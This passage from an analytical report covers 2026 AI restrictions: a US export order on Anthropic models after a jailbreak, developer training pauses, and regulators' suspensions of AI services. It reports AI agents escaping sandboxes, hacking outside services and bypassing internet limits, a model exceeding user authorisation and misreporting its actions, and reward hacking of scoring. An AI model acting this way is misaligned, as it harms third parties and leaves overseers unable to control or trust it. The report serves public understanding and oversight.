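Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas about when to restrict a model. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two. Under an incremental-risk approach, the government asks whether the model gives an adversary anything new. Under a capability-based approach, a dangerous ability is enough to justify a restriction, even if other models have it too. The incremental approach avoids pointless restrictions, but officials who wait for proof that an ability is new may act too late,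 because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread.

Anthropic argued in its defence that the added risk was small. The best argument for the government is that Mythos was more capable than anything else on the market and only its safeguards kept those abilities from the public, so one gap in the safeguards might lead to worse ones. Anthropic had said that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

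Anthropic seems right about the specific finding. The government reasonably worried about future findings, but Amazon's report was weak evidence for that worry. Fixing a single bypass would not remove it, yet Sacks said the government wanted only a fix.

### Precaution or punishment

The order was more clearly precautionary than Italy's, because officials were trying to prevent future cyberattacks and had not publicly accused Anthropic of breaking any law. But some critics saw it as retaliation. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the military use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

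Sacks denied any connection. An administration official said no other model was as capable as Mythos, and that future models at that level would also have to go through the government before release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 26 June another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. This makes it less likely that retaliation was the whole motive, although that developer, unlike Anthropic, was not under an order.

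### Whether using a model exports it

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a notice that immediately imposes an export licence requirement on one company, without public consultation. The department had fairly regularly sent such letters to companies selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It keeps the letters private and often sends them before issuing public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on 16 June.

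Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

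Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the first provision is an odd basis for an order that covered nearly every foreigner in the world. The letter did not name any military intelligence use for the models. Mayer Brown accepts that officials had some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

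Whether Anthropic was exporting anything is a harder question. Sending someone abroad a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would almost certainly be an export of technology. But ordinary users never receive the weights; they send text to Anthropic's computers and get text back.

Commerce relied on the "deemed export" rule to reach foreigners inside the United States. The rule treats a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. For example, a company that shows controlled chip designs to a Canadian engineer in California has exported them to Canada. Under the department's theory, Anthropic would also export Fable to Canada if the same engineer used it to edit an email.

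Lawyers have several reasons to doubt this theory:

- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, said in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.
- BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treat the remote use of cloud software as something other than an export, and they were still on its website in June.
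- In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Its supporters would hardly need the bill if BIS already had that power, although legislators sometimes pass laws just to remove doubt.

Commerce could answer that access to a model lets people copy it through distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. The deemed export rule excludes the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

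Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggested another theory, that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology. An answer might contain information needed to develop a cyberattack tool. This theory is closer to what officials feared, but it covers only the dangerous answers. To justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was the fact in dispute. Lutnick's letter also applied to the models as a whole and did not mention individual answers.

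Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible, but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard Law Review essay, written with access to the text, called the authority "novel and uncertain". The government's position is strongest for Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights, and much weaker for the public. But some of the employees barred from that work might have been needed to fix the safeguards.

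### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

No court has ruled on the legal theory behind the order. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington. The company, whose developers include Canadians working in Canada, said that losing Fable had caused "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the court to set the order aside, arguing that no existing export control covered access to a model in the cloud.

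Legion dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) confirms. Anthropic was not a party. It had sued over the Pentagon's sanctions but chose to negotiate over the June order. Negotiating probably brought the models back faster than a lawsuit would have, but the government can use the same legal theory again without having defended it in court.

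On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also asked Lutnick for an explanation, sending him twelve questions published in the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, what criteria it would use to lift the order and who would decide. They also asked whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. They set a deadline of 26 June.

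At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that is-informed letters did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026). He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

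Kessler's answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of CAISI's testing. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is a company's summary of its regulator's opinion, and even very strong safeguards might not be enough for a model this capable. But if Anthropic's summary is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that the government treated as inadequate when it issued the order.

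### Who lost access

More than 100 security experts and executives signed a letter asking the government to lift the order, saying it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them (Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026)). Defenders use these models to find flaws before attackers do and repair them. The British government's AI Security Institute also lost access while still testing the models.

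European politicians treated the shutdown as a warning about depending on American companies. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that other people can unplug infrastructure they control. An American industry source feared that foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). This loss of trust could outlast the order and so may be its most harmful effect, but so far it is mostly a prediction.

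The order probably did little direct harm to most users. The public had been able to use Fable for only three days, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were still available, so Legion's claim of existential harm is hard to accept at face value. Anthropic's argument that weaker models could do the same things also weakens defenders' complaints. If those models could find the flaws in Amazon's report, defenders could use them for the same work. The harm was greater for organisations that needed capabilities only Mythos had.

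### How the models came back

| Date in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Available to a small group of partners | Available to the public |
| 12 June | Offline for everyone | Offline for everyone |
| 26 June | Licence no longer needed for organisations on a government list, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff | Still offline |
| 30 June | Licence requirement withdrawn | Licence requirement withdrawn |
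| 1 July | Back for a set of US organisations, with wider access under discussion | Back for users worldwide |

The Commerce Department first approved Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could use the models, because Mythos had few users and the government knew who they were. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

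The main technical change was a new classifier for Fable. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to the less capable Opus 4.8. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic gave no figure for this, so outsiders can't weigh the lost usefulness against the gain in security. By the company's own account, the gain was small because the technique had never exposed anything dangerous.

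Anthropic also promised to give government testers access to future models and their safeguards before a broad release, if the models significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government research. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick cited the company's commitments to detect security risks, work with the government on release protocols and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026).

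These promises may matter more than the classifier, because they apply to models Anthropic has not yet built. Trump's 2 June executive order had set up only a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't take part. One person familiar with the dispute, quoted in Axios, had already called the result a "de-facto licensing regime".

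The government did not publish a standard for when it would restrict a model or let it return. Officials described the threshold as anything at Mythos's level, without saying how they would measure that. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, but another developer could not test its own model against that. Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. The criteria are how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first two, but the scale is a voluntary proposal and does not bind the government.

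The order also did not limit training, so Anthropic could keep developing new models. It could also keep using Fable and Mythos internally as long as no foreign employee had access. Excluding those employees for two weeks may have slowed some of its research, but the company launched another model, Claude Sonnet 5, at about the time the government lifted the controls.

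## Frontier developers' own pauses in 2026

In the months following the June order, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped parts of their training and testing after AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. Both companies called these halts pauses, but the halts were very different.

Most of the halts concerned reinforcement learning (RL), a late stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good results. During RL, a model often runs code or uses a browser, so it can do damage before its release. Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, doesn't involve such actions.

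| Company | What stopped | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, after the July incident | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | Until 1 October | A repaired gap and more security testing |
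| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended, from 28 September | No published condition |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Under five weeks | New rules for evaluators |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, longer for some | A new monitoring system, and manual review for some |

### OpenAI's first halt

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes these events and announces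 the two-week halt in reinforcement learning. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

OpenAI also slowed down because it concluded on 7 August that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during the development of such a model even if no release is planned. OpenAI delayed the release and voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, so this delay was more clearly precautionary than the halt in RL.

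The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, as the company had feared, and judged its safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI had therefore made the restart conditional on better containment. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. This extra computing will still be needed long after the two weeks are over.

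### The September pause

On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would never resume training that model. It then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a model, so the pause also covered employees' use of these models with tools.

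The wording leaves some doubt about how much training stopped. If "with tool-use" applies to all three activities, pretraining could have continued. OpenAI later announced that it had resumed "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference", which fits this narrower reading. Many headlines said only that OpenAI had paused training.

Accounts of the trigger also differ. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, placed the decision hours after OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI attributed the pause to the 20 September incident. The company knows its own reasons best, but it had waited several days to widen the halt, so public attention may have influenced the timing.

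OpenAI's conditions for resuming were that it confirm it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. The teams of AI agents it used for this found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these problems and resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped only the affected run. If the Associated Press has the timing right, the wider pause lasted about six days.

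The red-teaming results are good evidence that the pause was worthwhile, since training would otherwise have continued with flaws that agents could exploit. The pause also led OpenAI to train frontier models without live internet access, giving them stored copies of web pages instead. The restriction will stay until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* noted that the company had not explained what those safeguards would be.

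### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra that it had planned to launch in October. In tests the new model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

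This decision restricted a product but not its development. OpenAI could keep studying the model, and the announcement did not bar its staff from using it. Unlike with the European launch delays, no regulator had objected or was known to be about to. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited the model as an example of one the company was holding back.

Shelving the release was probably a bigger sacrifice for OpenAI than a short training pause, since the company gave up a product shortly before its developer conference. It was also OpenAI's only halt prompted by tests of how a model behaved rather than by a security failure or a dangerous ability.

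### Anthropic's narrower halts

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during outside cyber evaluations. In response, it paused all outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones too. For several weeks it also paused higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

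By 31 August, when Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the evaluations had resumed. Outside testers now had to commit to cutting off internet access by default, checking the test environment before each evaluation and monitoring the model in real time. Most RL had also resumed, with an automated monitor in the riskier environments. Some environments still needed manual review or an improved monitor.

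Developers and governments use evaluations to learn what a model can do, so a long pause in testing would leave them knowing less about the danger. Pausing training doesn't have this drawback. Pausing evaluations makes sense only if the developer also holds back the model or repairs the tests quickly, as Anthropic did.

Anthropic had taken other steps before the incidents became public, acting on its own warning signs rather than waiting for an accident. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after the model began to exploit flaws in its scoring. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Training could apparently continue during the freeze, so it was closer to an inspection than a shutdown.

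Anthropic was much slower to notice the incidents in its outside evaluations. A congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar notes that the earliest was in April and that Anthropic began searching its records only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. The letter expresses doubt that Anthropic's own systems would ever have found the problem. Anthropic has admitted that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. A developer can't pause in response to a problem it hasn't noticed, and a rival's disclosure seems to have prompted Anthropic's search.

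### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic had committed to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, Axios reported. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

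Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused to add safety measures while others carried on, the others would set the pace, possibly with weaker safeguards. Microsoft's president made a similar argument in 2020 about leaving the facial recognition market to less careful companies.

One objection is that the new policy drops the promise when people would most need it, because a developer has the strongest reason to cut corners in a close race. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is. A defender could reply that a company under that much pressure would break an unconditional promise anyway, and that an honest weaker policy is better than a strong one nobody believes.

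Anthropic's reasoning is sound for dangers that any developer could create. If five companies are about to build a model that can design a pathogen, a halt by one may only change who builds it first. But the reasoning doesn't apply to the incidents of 2026, because a company whose agents might attack other people's computers can remove that danger by stopping its agents, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic stopped some of its agents that summer without the pledge. The pledge would have mattered more for a long and expensive halt, which neither company has attempted.

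### Whether anyone could check

Outsiders learned about most of these pauses late. OpenAI announced the two-week halt in RL after it was over. The company disclosed only on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the pause was still in force.

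Anthropic's public position was also hard to interpret. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August Anthropic was insisting it had no need to slow down. Anthropic's later account suggests that it was already keeping some RL environments offline. Both could be true, since a company can pause part of its training without slowing its main projects, but a reader in August couldn't have known about any partial pause.

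Two outside researchers may have been at OpenAI during part of its first halt. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI safety, each sent one person between 21 July and 11 August to review the company's monitoring. The researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to technical staff, but OpenAI had them accompanied and didn't let the devices they used leave its premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could remove sensitive details from the broad summary given to the public, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The nonprofits found several weaknesses and had not verified OpenAI's fixes when they published.

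This access was unusually deep, but it was meant to test the monitoring, and it ended before the September pause. To check a pause, an inspector would need a continuous record of what was running on the company's computers, including any it rented, and a definition of "most capable models" precise enough to apply to each job. Without that definition, a company could keep training a slightly smaller model and truthfully say that it had paused.

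A shelved release is much easier to check than a pause in training, because customers can see whether the product is on sale. But internal use of the model is as hard to observe as training.

Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry. Such a mechanism would also address its reason for dropping the pledge, because a developer could stop without having to take its rivals' word that they had stopped too. Neither company has published a method for verifying a halt in training.

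### Two ways to read the pauses

OpenAI halted work on its most capable models twice in three months while preparing to sell shares to the public, and it expects to "hit pause" again. It restarted both times, with no reported sign that the interruption had ruined its models. On an optimistic reading, these pauses suggest that a large developer can stop frontier training at short notice without ruining its models.

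Stopping a single run went less smoothly. In August OpenAI said its teams should pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. In September the automatic stop failed on one run, and staff were unsure whether the run should end. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. It's unclear whether that alert had top priority, but the delay is long for an agent that is already online.

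On a sceptical reading, OpenAI and Anthropic have shown only that they can stop briefly, for reasons they choose. No government ordered these halts, and President Trump said in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". The developers wrote the conditions and decided when they had met them. At OpenAI, an internal group advises on safeguards, the leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Every training halt with a known end lasted less than two months, and no rival is known to have stopped because OpenAI did.

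For long halts, the evidence better supports the sceptical reading. OpenAI could repair a network in days and test whether the repair worked. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases for frontier training as a distant goal, so a pause that depended on proving a model trustworthy might last for years. The company would also face growing pressure to restart as its competitors moved ahead. The September pause was too short for much of that pressure to build.

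## How suspensions end: the remedies demanded and the conditions for lifting

When a government stops an AI system, the operator usually can't decide for itself when to restart, as OpenAI did. Such stops can end in five ways:

- Conditions met: the operator does what the authority asked and the authority lifts the stop, as Italy did with ChatGPT.
- Expiry: a set period runs out and nobody extends it, as happened to California's moratorium on facial recognition with police body cameras.
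- Repeal: whoever imposed the stop withdraws it without asking the operator for anything, as Virginia's legislators did.
- A court's decision: a judge annuls the stop or suspends it.
- The operator's exit: the operator leaves the market or closes the product, as Uber did in Arizona.

No court appears to have ended any of the main bans or suspensions since 2018. The Court of Rome annulled OpenAI's fine but left in place the order that had suspended ChatGPT, and Legion LegalTech dropped its lawsuit over Fable 5 once the model was available again. A court case usually outlasts these bans and suspensions, so an operator that wants its product back has good reason to negotiate.

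Authorities have asked operators for three kinds of remedy: disclosure, a change to the product, and proof of safety. Disclosure means informing users or the authority, for example through a privacy notice, a risk assessment or a signed statement. Outsiders can check that a company has published a notice but can seldom tell whether it is accurate.

Product changes, such as an opt-out form, an age gate or a block on certain images, alter what the system does or allows. Outsiders can often check them by using the product. When Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, handled a complaint about sexual deepfakes, it did its own testing of the image function of xAI's chatbot Grok. However, users can't see changes behind the interface, such as the removal of names from training data.

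Proof of safety is evidence that the system is now unlikely to cause the harm in question. An outsider can check this evidence only with the operator's data and an agreed standard for what is safe enough, and outsiders have usually had neither.

### Brazil's order against Meta's AI training

In the summer of 2024, Meta planned to train its AI models on public posts in Brazil and Europe. It postponed the European plan on 14 June, but its new privacy policy took effect in Brazil on 26 June. On 2 July, Brazil's data protection authority (ANPD), acting on its own initiative, ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI across all its products. The order also protected people who didn't use them. The ANPD saw a risk of serious harm that would be hard to repair, and noted that Facebook alone had about 102 million active users in the country, according to O Povo's *Meta terá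 de suspender uso de dados na internet para treinar IA* (2024).

Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* describes four potential violations that the ANPD identified:

- Meta relied on legitimate interest, but posts and photos can reveal someone's religion, politics or sexuality, and Brazilian law doesn't accept that basis for such sensitive data. People who had posted for friends and family, often years earlier, also couldn't have expected this use.
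- Meta had told European users about the change by email and in its apps, but had not done the same for Brazilians.
- Brazilians had to go through eight steps to reach the opt-out form.
- Meta had not explained how the training served the interests of children, whose data Brazilian law specially protects.

Meta had to send the ANPD an amended privacy policy and a signed declaration from a responsible officer that the training had stopped, or pay R$50,000 for each day of non-compliance, according to Campos Thomaz Advogados' *ANPD orders precautionary suspension of processing of personal data* (2024). A declaration makes a named person answerable if the training continues, but it doesn't let outsiders see whether the training has stopped.

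Meta replied that it was more transparent than many of its competitors. Ronaldo Lemos, of a think tank in Rio de Janeiro, told Fortune (2024) that the ANPD's decision would very likely encourage other companies to disclose less. His worry is plausible, since the regulator acted after Meta announced its plans, and a company that said nothing might have escaped attention.

The ANPD refused to lift the order on 10 July because Meta had promised safeguards without giving dates or showing that any were in effect. It gave Meta five more working days to certify the halt because it accepted that the company could not, for technical reasons, confirm it within the original five. Notebookcheck reported that Meta also switched off generative AI features already live in Brazil while it negotiated. The order concerned training, so Meta seems to have done more than the order required.

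On 30 August, after 59 days, the ANPD let Meta resume training on adults' data. Meta had agreed to notify users by email and in its apps at least 30 days before training resumed, and to offer users and non-users an opt-out form that took fewer clicks. It also promised to replace names and other identifiers in the data and to guard against attempts to restore them. The notices began going out on 3 September, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2024), so if Meta kept its promise, training could not resume until early October.

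Users could check the notices and the form, but not whether Meta had removed identifiers or kept out the data of people under 18, which the ANPD still barred it from using. The decision did not explain how Meta would exclude minors' data or what would happen to any data it had used before the order.

The ANPD left the question of whether Meta could legally rely on legitimate interest to its main inspection, which has no publicly known outcome. In August 2026 it began monitoring 22 services, including Meta AI, under a law protecting children online, according to MLex's *Brazil's ANPD begins monitoring digital platforms, AI tools, app stores* (2026). On 3 November a São Paulo court provisionally barred Meta from training on content from outlets in three media associations. The Rio Times' *Brazil Court Stops Meta Training AI on News* (2026) put the fine at R$1 million a day, twenty times the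 ANPD's daily fine.

### DeepSeek's return to South Korean app stores

The Chinese company DeepSeek launched its chatbot app in South Korea in January 2025, and the app disappeared from the country's Apple and Google stores at 6 pm on 15 February. ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025) reports that South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission announced a suspension that would last until DeepSeek complied with data protection law. PBS's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) instead cites officials as saying that DeepSeek paused the downloads itself while it worked with them. Both accounts are plausible, since DeepSeek had admitted neglecting some of the country's rules and had reason to cooperate.

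The halt was also mild, since DeepSeek's website and existing installations of the app kept working. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* reported that the PIPC advised people who already had the app not to enter personal information.

On 24 April, the PIPC published its finding that DeepSeek had sent personal information to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. DeepSeek had also sent users' prompts, along with information about their devices and networks, to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology. DeepSeek said it had done this to improve the user experience and had blocked the transfer of prompts since 10 April, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules*.

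Downloads of DeepSeek resumed in South Korea on 28 April, 72 days after they stopped. DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy and published it in Korean, but had accepted only some of the PIPC's recommendations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The Annapurna Express' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* reported that users could now refuse to have their data sent to China and the United States.

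Outsiders can read the new policy and find the opt-out. Researchers may also be able to see what data the app sends from a phone, but not what DeepSeek's servers pass on afterwards. South Korea is not publicly known to have suspended the app again.

### Italy's block on DeepSeek

Italy's Garante had acted against DeepSeek two weeks before the South Korean halt. After a complaint from the consumer organisation Altroconsumo, it sent the company questions on 28 January 2025 and gave it 20 days to answer, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*.

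The two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and didn't plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. The Garante confirmed that the app was gone from the stores but found that registered users could still log in to the website. On 30 January it ordered both companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy, because the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU (Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025)). Its reading of the law seems right, since DeepSeek had offered its app in Italian stores and was still serving people in Italy.

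In its order, the Garante found that DeepSeek had published its privacy policy only in English, had not explained its legal basis for each use of data, and had no representative in the EU. DeepSeek could have corrected these faults by publishing new documents and appointing a representative. The Garante also objected that DeepSeek stored users' data in China, which would have been harder to change.

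The Garante called its order against DeepSeek "definitive", even though it had not finished its investigation. It had given OpenAI nine conditions for bringing ChatGPT back, but it gave DeepSeek none. The order also had no end date, so it was a ban, although the Garante reserved the right to make further decisions after the investigation. By August 2026, it had not linked any later decision to the order on its website. The order was addressed to DeepSeek, not to Italian internet providers, so its effect depended on DeepSeek's compliance, and DeepSeek denied that it had to obey.

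DeepSeek behaved differently in the two countries within a few weeks. It denied that Italian regulators had any authority over it, but the PIPC's chair, Ko Hak-su, said in March that the company considered the Korean market important and was trying to comply (The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws* (2025)). The value of the market is therefore a likely reason the two cases ended differently. But the regulators also behaved differently. The PIPC negotiated, while the Garante banned the service two days after sending its questions.

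Some objections to DeepSeek leave less room for negotiation. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, and outside services that use its model, from their systems. The department feared that sensitive data could reach China, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus*. A clearer privacy notice would not have resolved that concern.

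### The blocks on Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In January 2026 people were using Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January and Malaysia the next day, the first countries to do so (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January. Malaysia had already warned X, the social network that offers Grok, about safeguards that relied mainly on users reporting images after they were made (RSIS, 2026). These blocks were less precautionary than the data protection cases because the abuse was well documented and ongoing.

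Malaysia lifted its block after 12 days, on 23 January, if the date given in The Biggish's *Indonesia lifts Grok ban conditionally* is right. Its communications regulator said it had confirmed that X had put "additional preventive and security measures" in place but, as APSN (2026) noted, did not say what they were.

Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after 22 days. X had promised the communications ministry in writing that it would improve the service and obey the law, and said it had restricted certain features, according to Republic World (2026). The ministry said it would keep verifying the measures. An official, Alexander Sabar, said the ministry would "not hesitate" to block Grok again if it found violations, Marketing-Interactive reported. Neither country is publicly known to have blocked Grok again.

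Outsiders can partly check this remedy. A journalist can ask Grok to undress a photograph of a consenting adult and see whether it refuses. But one refusal doesn't show that Grok would refuse a differently worded request, and nobody should run the same test with pictures of children. Malaysia made checking harder by not naming the measures it had accepted.

### The cases compared

The table first lists stops that ended with conditions met, from shortest to longest, then those that ended in other ways and those still in force.

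| Stop | Duration | What the operator had to do | Evidence accepted | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September 2026 pause | 11 days, by its own count | Close a security gap and test further | OpenAI's own tests | Conditions met, as judged by OpenAI |
| Grok in Malaysia | 12 days | Add safeguards | Measures the regulator didn't name | Conditions met |
| Fable 5 | 18 days | Fix a bypass, by officials' account | A new classifier and commitments | Conditions met, though never published |
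| Grok in Indonesia | 22 days | Prevent sexualised images | A written commitment and restricted features | Conditions met, with continuing checks |
| ChatGPT in Italy | 29 days | Add notices, objection forms and an age gate | OpenAI's written statement | Conditions met |
| Bard in the EU | About a month | Answer questions about privacy | New notices and settings | Conditions met |
| Meta's training in Brazil | 59 days | Add notices, an easier opt-out and safeguards | A written plan | Conditions met, except for minors' data |
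| DeepSeek downloads in South Korea | 72 days | Comply with data protection law | A new policy and an opt-out | Conditions met in part |
| Meta's training in the EU | About 11 months | Answer privacy concerns | A revised plan and risk assessments | Conditions met |
| Uber's tests in Arizona | About two months | Get the state's consent | None | Operator's exit |
| Cruise in California | Over 13 months | Show that it had corrected its problems | None | Operator's exit |
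| Virginia's police ban | About a year | Nothing | None needed | Repeal |
| New Orleans' police ban | About 19 months | Nothing | None needed | Partial repeal |
| California's body camera moratorium | A fixed term | Nothing | None needed | Expiry |
| San Francisco's police ban | Since May 2019 | Nothing | None | In force |
| Amazon's police moratorium | Since June 2020 | Nothing, though Amazon first hoped for a law | None | In force |
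| X's posts from May to July 2024 | Since August 2024 | Give up the posts | An undertaking to the court | Permanent |
| DeepSeek in Italy | Since January 2025 | Stop processing Italian users' data | None | No lifting known |
| Siri AI on iPhones in the EU | Since September 2026 | Give rival assistants equal access | None | In force in early November |
| Waymo on California freeways | Since 11 November 2026 | Show effective corrective action | None | In force on 18 November |

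### Why some stops end quickly

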